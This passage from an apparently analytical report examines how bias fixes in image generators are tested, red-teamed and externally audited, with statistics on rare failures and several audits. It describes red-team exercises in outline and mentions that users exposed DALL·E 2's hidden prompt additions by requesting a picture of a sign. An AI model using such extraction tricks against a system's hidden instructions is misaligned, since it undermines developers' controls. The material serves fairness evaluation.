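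Another method did much worse when the prompts changed, contrary to its paper's claim that it is "equally effective across diverse prompts". *LightFair* (2025) retrains the part of the model that converts the prompt into numbers. With a standard template on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced gender bias from 0.73 to 0.30, where 0 means equal shares. With 30 occupation-related captions from an existing image collection, bias fell only from 0.61 to 0.48, and results varied widely. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the template score fell from 0.85 to 0.33, but the score fell only from 0.65 to 0.54 for pictures of two people and from 0.70 to 0.62 for pictures of three.

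The main tests of these four methods use English prompts, so they don't show whether the fixes work in other languages. They may not. In Wei and colleagues' test, Kolors drew nearly equal numbers of men and women from English prompts but almost no women from Chinese ones, so a correction of the right size for English could be far too small for Chinese. Researchers could easily test this by translating the prompts they already have.

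### Editing a photo

Many image tools can also edit a photo that the user supplies. Someone who uploads a portrait and asks to appear as a doctor expects to keep their own skin tone and apparent race. A fix that varies the people shown for the prompt "a doctor" would do harm if the product applied it to this edit.

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three open editing models on 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age ranges. Each model edited every portrait 20 times, following a different instruction each time, such as showing the person as a politician or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two vision-language models compared the resulting 5,040 images with the originals.

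Depending on the editing model, 62–71% of the edited portraits had lighter skin than the originals. The figure was 72–75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. Apparent race changed in 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of white people.

Human raters also found that skin-tone changes differed by race, but they saw much less lightening overall. On a five-point scale where 3 means no change, they gave the three editors average scores of 3.18 to 3.22, while the programs gave the same images averages of 3.46 to 3.64. The 62–71% figure is therefore probably too high. The differences between racial groups are also based on only 12 portraits per group.

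Seo and colleagues' fix was to add a description of the person's visible features, including skin tone, face shape and hair, to the instruction. They report that FLUX.2-dev's race-change score (from 1, no change, to 5) then fell by 1.48 for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people. The direction is plausible, but the sizes are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The reduction averages 0.87 across the seven groups, but FLUX.2-dev's average score before the fix was 1.62, so it could fall by at most 0.62 (author's calculation). The published reductions may come from a subset of worse cases.

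The fix also made the editors less likely to carry out the requested change, lowering the average success score by 0.43 points out of 5. A test of this kind of fix has to measure both whether the editor preserves race and whether it makes the requested change, because an editor that returned every photo unchanged would preserve race perfectly.

### The same instruction on five models

Users can try to fix bias themselves by asking for diversity in the prompt. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* compared neutral prompts with prompts that asked for diversity, using five models and five occupations (CEO, nurse, software engineer, teacher and athlete). The table averages the results over the occupations (author's calculations). The last two columns show by how many percentage points the share of women in each occupation differed from 50%.

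| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, with instruction | Distance from 50%, neutral | Distance from 50%, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% | 72% | 22 | 30 |
| Imagen 4 | 58% | 84% | 32 | 38 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 57% | 60% | 31 | 30 |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% | 78% | 50 | 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% | 82% | 50 | 48 |

Only SDXL Turbo moved clearly closer to equal shares. Grok-2 went from drawing no women as CEOs or software engineers to drawing only women. FLUX changed little on average, although women's share of its software engineers rose from 0% to 43%.

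The results for race were just as mixed. DALL·E 3's CEOs became more varied, going from 80% Asian, 10% Black and 10% white to 40% Asian, 20% Black and 40% white. SDXL Turbo's nurses went from all white to all Black, and FLUX's nurses went from 90% white to 83%.

With only ten images per occupation and prompt, many of the smaller changes could be chance. Even a balanced generator would miss 50% by about 12 points on average (author's calculation). But a change from no women to all women is too large to be chance, so the same instruction can have very different effects on different models. A developer who replaces the model behind a prompt rewriter should therefore test the rewriter again.

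### Models that other people fine-tune

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can train it further, for instance to draw in a particular style. This training changes the weights, so a fix made in them may not survive. Compressing a model for speed may also affect a fix, as the lower scores of SDXL's distilled versions suggested.

There are too many text-to-image models to test them all. The model-sharing site Hugging Face had about 56,000 when Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) wrote *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They tested 103 of them, released between August 2022 and December 2024, by having each model make three images apiece of 100 everyday objects.

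General-purpose models failed to draw a recognisable version of the requested object in 0.2% of images, compared with 5.4% for models tuned for art and 8.3% for those tuned for anime. The worst case was 79%. Art and anime models also scored worse on a combined measure that included unrequested objects. Some of this is intentional, since a model made to draw one set of characters will tend to draw them whatever the prompt.

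Vice and colleagues call all of these faults bias, but they didn't measure sex or race, and reducing one kind of bias doesn't necessarily reduce the other. By their measure, Stable Diffusion improved steadily from version 1.4 to 2.1 to 3.5, while *Newer Is Not Fairer* found no steady improvement in its gender skew. They also didn't test whether a demographic fix lasts through fine-tuning. Their study shows that fine-tuned models can behave very differently from general-purpose ones, which is a good reason not to assume that a test result still holds after fine-tuning. To find out whether a particular fix does, someone would have to run the same demographic test before and after fine-tuning.

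### When a result expires

The developer of a hosted product can change the model, the prompt rewriter, the filters or the guidance scale without telling anyone. A change made for other reasons can still undo a fix for bias. For example, a developer might shorten the rewriter's instructions to make the product faster and remove the line about diversity in the process. The product keeps its name, so a customer may not know that last month's test no longer applies.

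Announced updates also come quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.6 eight weeks after Images 2.5. A test result should therefore include a date as well as a version number, and people should trust it less as time passes.

The usual remedy in software is regression testing, which means rerunning the same test to see whether something that worked has stopped working. For an image generator, the tester keeps the prompts, settings and number of images the same. The labeller also has to stay the same, which is difficult if it is a hosted model that can change without notice. Relabelling some saved images in every round would reveal such a change, because the same images should get the same labels.

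Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares the product with its original result every week and uses the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could be as high as 93%. A threshold of 0.1% reduces that to about 5% but requires more images. Each round would need about 810 independent images instead of 370 to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of women from 45% to 35% (author's calculations).

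Comparing each round of tests only with the previous one is a mistake, because a decline of one point a week would look like noise each time but add up to ten points in ten weeks.

The testing schedule limits what the tester can detect. Gemini, for example, produced inaccurate historical images for about three weeks. A quarterly test would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of falling within those weeks.

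On services that allow a seed to be reused, such as Imagen, a tester could request the same few pictures every day between full tests and run the full test when one of them changes. Unchanged pictures are only weak evidence that the generator hasn't changed, since an update might affect other prompts.

Because repeated prompts are no longer held out, the tester should also add new prompts each round, drawn at random from the same pool as the originals. If the score on the old prompts stays steady while the score on the new ones falls, the fix has probably become specific to the test.

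## Red-teaming and review by people from the groups depicted

New prompts from the same pool can't reveal a bias that nobody thought to test for when building the pool. Red-teamers look for such biases by making up new prompts based on the images they get back. Programs can also propose biases to test, but mostly ones that people have already written about. People from the groups depicted often notice problems that both outsiders and labelling programs miss.

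### How a red-team exercise works

Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmful images, ran its first round from July to October 2023. Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) describe each stage in *Adversarial Nibbler*.

The organisers recruited through social media, the data-science site Kaggle and six hackathons at colleges, and offered a leaderboard and a chance to publish. 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 submitted a finding. Judging by website traffic, 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. This probably affected the findings, because people search for the stereotypes they know.

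The organisers asked participants for prompts that looked harmless but produced a harmful image. "Stereotypes & bias" was one of four categories of harm. The organisers kept the categories broad so that participants could use their own judgement.

Participants then explored freely. Each prompt returned up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without the models' names. The website recorded every attempt, including unsuccessful ones. One participant tried about 7,000 prompts and made more than a third of the 1,518 submissions, so Quaye and colleagues used only a random sample of that person's work in parts of their analysis.

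For each submission, participants recorded how the prompt worked, what the image actually showed, the type of harm and the group affected. Five professional raters then marked the prompt and the image as safe, unsafe or unsure.

The Nibbler contest had no scale for severity, which a developer needs to decide what to fix first. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), drawing on their work at Microsoft, say in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the same harmful image is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately provokes it. Biased images often come from ordinary prompts. In half of the Nibbler submissions, the participant reported using no particular trick.

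Testers looking for skewed shares have to record sets of images, not single ones. Microsoft's team tested an image generator with prompts about bosses and secretaries that didn't state anyone's gender, made 50 images per prompt and labelled them by hand. In their paper on the team's work, Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but not the counts. If all 50 images for a prompt had shown a male boss, the team could have been 95% confident that the prompt produced one at least 94% of the time (author's calculation). A search for bias can therefore also measure it, but only for the prompts tested.

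### A failure that occurs once in 1,000 images

A saved image proves that a generator can fail in a certain way. An unsuccessful search proves much less. If each image has an independent chance $p$ of showing the failure, the chance that $n$ images contain no failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 images, this gives (author's calculations):

| Images examined | Chance of seeing no failure |
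|---|---|
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

A tester who examines 1,000 images will therefore miss the failure more than a third of the time.

The table also assumes that the images are a random sample, and a red team's images aren't. Suppose one request in 1,000 mentions a certain festival, and the generator fails on all of those requests. A tester who celebrates the festival might find the failure with the first image, while a team that has never heard of it could examine 100,000 images and find nothing. A red team's failure to find a problem therefore doesn't establish an upper limit on how often the problem occurs in use.

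A search that finds failures doesn't show how common they are either. Ten failures in 500 images may mean that the generator often fails, or that the testers were good at finding its weak points.

The same arithmetic makes it easy to declare a fix too early. Suppose a red-teamer sees a degrading image from a prompt that produces one in every 1,000 tries on average. The developer changes the product, runs the prompt 20 more times and sees nothing wrong. Even if the change did nothing, there was a 98% chance of that result. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate was now below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 images, none of them degrading. Reliably detecting that the rate had halved would take about 47,000 images from each version (author's calculations).

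Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a red team that finds a harmful output may not know how likely that output is or why the prompt produced it. They treat red-teaming as a complement to benchmarks because it can discover kinds of harm that no benchmark covers yet.

### OpenAI's exercises

In February 2022, before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main recommendations was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI followed this advice, starting with about 400 people. The researchers couldn't test the diversity fix, which came five months later.

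Red-teamers explored four areas in DALL·E 3: bias, weapons, misinformation and sexual imagery. OpenAI wrote in the system card that red-teaming was "not intended to be a comprehensive assessment" of the risks or of whether the company had dealt with them thoroughly. A customer therefore can't treat the red-teaming as proof that a fix worked.

The DALL·E 3 system card mentions biases that OpenAI's score for gender and race in rewritten prompts could not detect. The model strongly associated blindness and deafness with certain objects, tended towards a Western point of view, and by default drew people who matched conventional ideals of beauty. OpenAI didn't publish rates for these biases, so there is no baseline for judging whether later versions improved.

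By 2025, OpenAI had turned thousands of red-team conversations into an automated test for 4o image generation. In those conversations, outside testers from its own network and from the company Scale AI had tried to get the system to break the rules. OpenAI also generated thousands of synthetic conversations. The system produced safe outcomes 97.1% of the time on the human set and 97.5% on the synthetic one. OpenAI took this as further evidence that its policies worked consistently, but similar overall rates don't show that the two sets exposed the same failures.

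An automated test of this kind lets a developer run the same conversations on every later version. This one scored only whether the output broke OpenAI's rules and whether the system refused a request that the rules allowed. A system that produced twenty pictures of white men for "a successful person" would get a perfect score on both. OpenAI measured demographic skew separately, with its own under-specified prompts. If a red-teamer found a new stereotype that broke no rule, the developer couldn't tell from either score whether a later version still produced it.

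### Who confirms a stereotype?

The Nibbler raters mostly agreed with participants about sexual images but rarely about stereotypes:

| Type of harm | Images flagged by participants | By at least one of five raters | By at least two | By at least three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |

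Raters could choose a different category from the participant's, which explains why some of their totals are higher.

Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype, and note that the 14 raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Another explanation is that the raters judged one image at a time. Someone who sees a single picture of a poor Somali village can't know whether the generator always depicts Somalia that way. Some participants may also have flagged images that weren't stereotyped.

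A developer who kept only the findings that most raters confirmed would have had three bias cases left for testing a fix. But counting every participant's complaint as a failure might lead the developer to spend time on images that almost nobody objects to.

One reason to ask the people depicted is that outsiders may prefer stereotypical images. *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation* (Thieme, Marques and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hall and colleagues in which annotators from outside a region tended to favour exaggerated, stereotypical images of it and overlook realistic ones.

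### What disabled people noticed

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 disabled people discussed generated images. Participants found that the generators repeatedly reduced each disability to a few stock figures. According to a summary by Thieme and colleagues, the people in the images tended to look sad, lonely, inactive or incapable, and equipment such as wheelchairs was often more prominent than the person. Participants called such images "dehumanizing". Labelling images by sex, race and age would not detect these patterns.

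The 2024 study identified 17 stereotypes. Mack, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images*, separated those that a single image can show from those that appear only across a set, such as a disproportionate focus on wheelchairs. They sorted the first kind into four groups:

- images that invite pity
- images that make disabled people look extraordinary, for instance as superheroes
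- images centred on medicine or death
- images that draw assistive technology wrongly or give it too much attention

Two researchers then wrote definitions and refined them until they could label images consistently. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.74 to 0.79 out of 1 for three of the groups but only 0.37 for medicine and death, although they still gave the same answer for 90% of images in that group. This could happen if the stereotype was rare, because people who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. The focus groups' observations could therefore become labels for a larger test, though some would be more reliable than others.

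The people who choose the prompts also influence what a study finds. *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations of Disability, Health, and Accessibility* (2025) had 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or access needs write and edit their own prompts. They found harms involving disability in combination with race and class. Tests of one attribute at a time could miss such harms.

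Communities don't all want the same pictures. Thieme and colleagues worked for three months with a Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments, a Kenyan one for people of short stature and an American one for people with dwarfism. The first organisation's representative struggled to find a picture online that avoided stereotypes such as a white man with sunglasses, a cane and a guide dog. The American representative said she would accept some pictures of strangers staring at a person with dwarfism, because this happens in real life. A program that checked only for negative scenes would count those pictures as failures.

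Each representative then rated about 300 images from GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on a five-point scale. This is a practical way to collect a community's preferences, but it can't measure how often the generators fail, because the researchers had already removed clearly offensive images. Because only one person rated images for each organisation, the scores also can't show how much its members disagree.

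General users may want different images from the ones disabled people want. In an experiment with 103 people, Mack and colleagues found that a one-page lesson on disability stereotypes made participants less likely to use stereotyped images. But participants wanted the people in the images to "look" disabled, and some would accept a stereotype for that. A developer who judged a fix by general users' approval might reject the version that disabled people preferred.

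### What South Asian reviewers noticed

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues worked with 15 people from Pakistan, 13 from India and 8 from Bangladesh. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed what made a depiction good or bad, and afterwards suggested prompts. The researchers used the suggestions to write 120 prompts and ran each on two of four generators, chosen at random. In the second session, participants reviewed four images for each of four or five prompts.

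One of the three kinds of failure participants noticed was that generators couldn't depict many South Asian subjects. For example, the generators could recognisably imitate Monet and Picasso but failed to imitate well-known painters from all three countries.

The image generators also substituted a dominant culture for a less powerful one. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants thought that the prompt "South Asian family" produced Indian-looking clothes, and images for a Bangladeshi language day contained Hindi text. Within India, a Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) noticed that a picture of a Dalit family celebrating Diwali showed upper-caste customs.

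Participants also objected to clichés. A prompt about people spending their day in Peshawar returned a dusty street with a few rickshaws and none of the city's markets or old buildings. Images of a political protest in Pakistan showed every man in traditional dress, although many men there wear Western clothes. Participants objected to seeing headscarves on Muslim women in every picture, but not to seeing them in pictures of a religious festival.

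A face classifier would miss nearly all of this. It might correctly label everyone in the Diwali picture as Indian, but it has no category for caste. Some of the findings would be easy to turn into repeatable tests, such as a program that checks whether writing in pictures of Bangladesh uses the Bengali script. Judging whether a celebration looks Dalit would probably still require people familiar with Dalit celebrations.

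Qadri and colleagues don't claim to have measured how often these failures occur. Four images per prompt are too few to estimate a rate, and the researchers chose the final prompts themselves. They recruited only English speakers, many of them academics, and say the participants may mostly represent wealthier city dwellers. People from a depicted group can also overlook problems, especially ones that affect parts of the group they don't belong to.

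### Turning a complaint into a count

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* described what developers should look for, and later researchers counted how often it appeared. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) used six prompts of the form "A person with…" and a program that listed the objects and other concepts in the images. For "a person with a disability", nearly 100% of the images contained a wheelchair. For "a chronic illness", many showed people in hospital beds with their faces covered.

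*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark for disability stereotypes and reported that general prompts about disability still consistently produced wheelchairs in every model tested. This is reasonably good evidence that the problem has persisted, but the two studies used different tests, so they can't show whether the rate has changed.

A count like this works well for a before-and-after comparison, but a developer could improve it without solving the problem. Suppose a fix cuts the share of images with wheelchairs from 100% to 30%, but the other 70% now show blind people in dark glasses. A disabled reviewer would probably object to the new images for the same reason as the old ones.

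### Rating the old and new versions blind

A tester can check whether a fix removed what reviewers had objected to by showing the same people images from both versions without telling them which is which. Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues came close to this with a research model in *SCoFT* (2024). They recruited people from China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria to collect 150 to 200 captioned images of each culture, then used the images to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. The training pushed the model's output towards those images and away from what it would otherwise have generated.

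Fifty-one people who had lived in one of the five countries for at least five years judged the results. Each page of the survey showed four images made from the same prompt and seed, one from the original model and three from versions with increasing amounts of the fix. Participants ranked the images, shown in random order, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst).

| Average rank | Original model | Full fix |
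|---|---|---|
| Match with the description | 3.09 | 1.83 |
| Cultural representation | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| Least stereotypical | 2.98 | 1.91 |
| Least offensive | 3.07 | 1.78 |

If the fix had made no difference, every average would be close to 2.5. The full fix also came first in the combined ranking for every country except India, where it came second to a partial version.

The original model scored slightly higher than the model with the full fix on CLIP, an automatic measure of how well images match their prompts (0.813 against 0.799), but participants thought the fixed model matched the prompts much better. Liu and colleagues conclude that the CLIP score is unsuitable for judging how well a model depicts a culture.

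The study is good evidence that the fix improved individual pictures, but a ranking can't show whether the best of four images is acceptable. Because each page included only one image per version, participants couldn't easily notice a recurring cliché. They also weren't judging a released product. OpenAI did evaluate a product, DALL·E 2, in 2022, but it asked users only about diversity.

A developer could adapt the method to a product by showing reviewers two unlabelled sets of, say, 12 images for each prompt. Reviewers would say which set was better and whether each was acceptable. Newer generators often make sharper pictures, which could reveal the version. The tester should therefore also ask reviewers to guess which set is newer, because the test isn't blind if they usually guess correctly.

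The number of reviewers matters more than the number of pictures each one sees, since one person's ratings all reflect the same taste. If each of 12 reviewers were equally likely to prefer the old or the new version overall, a split of 10 to 2 or wider would occur about 4% of the time, and a split of 9 to 3 or wider about 15% of the time (author's calculations).

The original reviewers are the best judges of whether a fix resolves their complaints. But the developer has seen those complaints and may have fixed the output only for the prompts that led to them, so the tester should also recruit new people from the same group and let them write their own prompts.

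## External audits of released products

An external audit is a test of a system by people who do not work for its developer. Auditors can measure how biased a product is on the day they test it, but they usually have to guess how much a fix contributed. To show reviewers old and new images side by side, they need both versions of the product, and often only the developer has them.

### What an outsider can reach

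Auditors can use the developer's app, its API or, for an open model, the weights themselves. Products differ, but this is the usual position:

| | App | API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See the rewritten prompt | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if there is a rewriter |
| Reuse a seed | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Switch a fix off | No | Rarely | Often |
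| Rerun an old version | No | Until the developer retires it | Yes |
| Know when something changed | If the developer announces it | If the developer announces it | Yes |

API access varies most. OpenAI's API returned the rewritten prompts for DALL·E 3, and Google lets Imagen customers switch off its prompt rewriter, so auditors could compare Imagen's output with and without it. Most hosted products hide their standing instructions and filters, though DALL·E 2 users exposed words OpenAI was adding to their prompts by requesting images of a person holding a sign, on which the added words appeared.

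Audits of the same named product can also reach opposite results. For *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) used ChatGPT in March and April 2024 to make DALL·E 3 images of people at work. The jobs ranged from those in which over 90% of Finnish workers are women to those in which under 10% are. Of the 311 usable images, 39 (13%) showed women. Hammad and Sowah, who used OpenAI's API, found that women were the majority in the images for 28 of 30 professions.

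The access route might explain the difference, since OpenAI has acknowledged that DALL·E 3 behaved differently in ChatGPT and the API. Differences in occupations, wording and dates may also have contributed.

Outside auditors often have to use someone else's published result as the "before" measurement. To test whether newer generators were less biased than DALL·E 2, Leppälampi and colleagues built on an earlier study of more than 15,000 DALL·E 2 images and generated four images per occupation themselves. Because the two studies used different prompts and sample sizes, comparing them can show that a stereotype persists, but not how much it has weakened.

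### Less bias, but from what?

Suppose auditors run the same prompts with the same labeller in January and June, and find women in 20% of a product's images the first time and 40% the second. The developer announced a fix in March, then replaced the model in April without announcing it.

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% (January audit) | Unknown |
| New model | Unknown | 40% (June audit) |

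If the new model would have drawn 20% women without the fix, the fix accounts for the whole rise. If it would have drawn 40%, the fix now does nothing. If it would have drawn 50%, the fix is lowering women's share. The audits are consistent with all three cases, and generating more images in June wouldn't distinguish between them.

Auditors can narrow down the reasons for a change in results by testing often. A jump in the week a fix is announced has fewer rival explanations than a difference between two tests five months apart. Auditors can also run the same prompts each time on a downloaded model, whose weights don't change. If its results change too, something in the auditors' own setup has changed, most likely the labeller.

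Neither method separates changes that the developer released together. For that, auditors need one of the unknown cells in the table.

### Two hosted models and four prompts

For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Roberto Balestri of the University of Bologna tested two widely used products in early 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He used the API versions available on 28 January and ran each of four prompts 400 times on each product. Every prompt ended with the word "photorealistic". He then used DeepFace to label the 3,200 images by sex and race.

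| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The two products have opposite defaults, and pooling them would give an unremarkable 61.5% women. GPT's default also changes between near-synonyms in the prompt. It almost never draws women for "a human being" but favours them for "someone", so an auditor who tried only one of these prompts would miss the difference.

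These gender results are unlikely to come from labelling errors. The same classifier labelled 99.5% of one set as women and 99.2% of another as men, so it can't be mislabelling many people of either sex.

The results for race have no such internal check, because DeepFace gave nearly every image the same label. It classed 96.4% of the people as white (95.9% for Gemini and 96.9% for GPT). An auditor could add one by also requesting, say, "a Black person" and "an Asian person" and confirming that the classifier labels the people in those images correctly.

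The skin-tone measurements cast some doubt on Gemini's figure. About 15% of the people in its images had skin in the three darkest of the six Fitzpatrick types (author's calculation), but DeepFace labelled only 4% as non-white. Balestri attributes some of the darker readings to make-up and warm lighting. DeepFace may also have labelled some Latino or Middle Eastern people as white.

For GPT, the mismatch is in the opposite direction. DeepFace labelled 38 people as Black, but only about four images had skin in the three darkest types (author's calculation), so the colour measurement may have classified dark skin as lighter than it was. Both methods still found very few dark-skinned people in GPT's images.

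Balestri suggests that Gemini's female skew may be an overcorrection from an effort to counter male bias in the training data. An outsider can't test this without a version of the model that lacks the intervention. The results for race also fit the theory poorly, since a general effort to add diversity would probably not leave 96% of people white. Gemini's default woman also looked young (the average estimated age across all its images was about 26), so a learned preference for conventionally attractive portraits would explain the skew about as well.

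### Is 97% white a step back from 67%?

OpenAI reported in 2025 that 67% of the individuals drawn by 4o were white. The 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5 is much higher, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the labeller, the prompts and the model all differed, and the access route may have too.

Labelling errors could explain only some of the gap. If the true share of white people in the GPT images were 67%, DeepFace would have had to label about 91% of everyone else as white to reach 96.9% (author's calculation). In Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test, DeepFace labelled race correctly 87.7% of the time across four groups.

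That test left out Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom labellers are more likely to confuse with white people. These two groups made up 10% of the individuals in OpenAI's results. If DeepFace had labelled all of them as white, OpenAI's 67% would have become 77%, leaving a gap of about 20 percentage points.

Differences in the prompts could plausibly account for the rest of the gap. OpenAI used requests such as "a happy person" and "a doctor", while Balestri named no mood or job. In Wei and colleagues' study of eight open models, adding the word "disgusted" raised the white share by 32 points, more than the whole gap here. But the white share barely changed among Balestri's four prompts, so wording may affect race less than gender in GPT Image 1.5.

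The model may also have become more biased, or the fix may have been in a part of the system that Balestri didn't test. If ChatGPT adds variety when it writes a prompt for the image model, a programmer who sends "a person" straight to the API won't get that variety. Both figures could then accurately describe what different customers received.

Separating these explanations would require running both sets of prompts on both models through the same route, with one labeller. OpenAI could do this easily, but an outsider would need OpenAI's complete prompt list and continued access to the older model.

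### Place names, jobs and surnames

A November 2026 audit by Mucher, Pham and colleagues, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, covers many more prompts. They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell with prompts naming one of 50 occupations, 50 places or 50 surnames, such as "A person from Baltimore" and "A person with the last name Charles". They made 100 images per prompt with each model, 45,000 in all.

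These details don't state a person's race, but US census data show how they correlate with it. American courts have long accepted such proxies as evidence of discrimination, for instance when a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods. The details also give each prompt its own reference distribution, so the auditors don't have to apply one national average to both Baltimore and a mostly white town.

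Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the images as white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other. Mucher and colleagues then compared the generated shares $P$ with the census shares $Q$:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

This total variation distance is the share of images that would have to show someone from a different group to match the census. It was 0.310 for Flux, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. A generator that produced each group at its census rate would still score about 0.06 for a prompt with a racial mix like that of the whole US, because 100 random images rarely match the target exactly (author's calculation).

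The published margins of error, about half a percentage point, are too narrow for a claim about prompts in general. Scores varied so much between prompts that another set of 150 similar prompts could easily move each average by two or three points (author's calculation). Flux and Imagen are therefore tied, while Stable Diffusion is clearly further from the census.

The average is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers chose the jobs, places and surnames with the highest shares of each racial group. A model with one default will do especially badly on such a list, which makes the list good for exposing defaults. But the 31% doesn't mean that 31% of customers get the wrong person.

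All three models generated too few Black people relative to the census. Imagen had the largest shortfall, with 172 people labelled Black in about 15,000 images. It fell below the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion generated too few white people and, for prompts such as "a CEO", too many Asian people.

For the surnames "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim", all three models came within 0.1 of the census. This is mild evidence against overcorrection, since a fix that added random diversity to every request would have produced many people named Chen who didn't look Asian. Results were worse for "Charles", a surname more common among Black Americans. The models seem to respond more to a name's national origin than to its racial distribution within the US.

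The results for Hispanic people are the least reliable. On a sample of 300 images, agreement between the two human labellers was 0.786 out of 1, and their average agreement with Gemini was 0.715. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.463, and Gemini often labelled people as Hispanic when the human labellers considered them white. If Gemini did this in 10% of the images for a prompt, it could change the distance by up to 0.10.

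Mucher and colleagues also measured how similar the faces were. In all three models, people labelled Black looked more alike than people in other groups. A developer could therefore raise the share of Black people by having a model generate much the same face repeatedly, and the model would pass a test that only counted the people in each group.

The three models also differ in how easily auditors can retest them later. Anyone can keep a copy of Stable Diffusion and run the same 150 prompts in 2028. Once Google retires the version of Imagen they tested, auditors will have to rely on the saved images.

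### Two waves and one pooled result

In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) tested the same three products twice, four weeks apart. They made 1,344 images with DALL·E 3 (through Microsoft's Bing), Midjourney 6.1 and the SDXL version of Stable Diffusion, half between 1 and 8 March 2025 and half between 29 March and 6 April.

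The researchers pooled the two waves and didn't report what, if anything, changed between them. They included the second wave to make it less likely that a brief fluctuation had produced the results, which is a reasonable precaution but not a before-and-after test of a fix.

The researchers published their data, so anyone can separate the waves, but only a very large change would be detectable. Each wave had 32 images per product for prompts such as "a person". At that size, the women's share would have had to rise from 50% to about 82% to give an 80% chance of detecting the change (author's calculation). OpenAI launched 4o image generation between the waves, on 25 March, but the researchers used DALL·E 3 both times, so the data can't show the effect of that launch.

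The pooled results show the share of women in 64 images per cell. Every prompt began with "color portrait photograph of".

| Prompt | DALL·E 3 | SDXL | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 48.4% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| "a warm person" | 45.3% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| "a competent person" | 28.1% | 0% | 42.2% |

Adding "competent" to the prompt reduced the share of women in every product's images, and SDXL's images then included no women. Testers who used only "a person" would have missed this and would have had reason to think that SDXL's problem was too few men.

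The researchers had preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. They had predicted more men than women for the prompt "a person", but found the opposite in two of the three products. They also had to replace their planned measure of smiling, because everyone DALL·E 3 drew was smiling and almost nobody in Midjourney's pictures was. Preregistration lets readers see which results the researchers had expected and where they changed their methods.

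Weinmann and colleagues suggest that the surplus of women may come from fixes already in place, and cite OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 as an example. Their results don't fit that example well, since OpenAI's product was the one closest to an even split. They also suggest that the word "color" may have led the models towards women. With an open model like SDXL, anyone could test this by deleting the word.

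DALL·E 3 also had the most even split for "a person" but the largest differences in how it posed men and women. In a separate set of 768 portraits that specified "a man" or "a woman", the women tilted their heads more than the men did, and the women's faces took up less of the picture. Earlier research links both features to lower status.

### When auditors went back to face analysis

The best-known retest of this kind concerned programs that classify faces. In May 2017, *Gender Shades* measured how often gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii mislabelled photographs of members of parliament. The researchers sent each company the results in December 2017 without naming the others, and published the names in February 2018.

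In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs. They divided people into four groups by sex and by lighter or darker skin, and calculated the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't included.

| Company | Gap in 2017 | Gap in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
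| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
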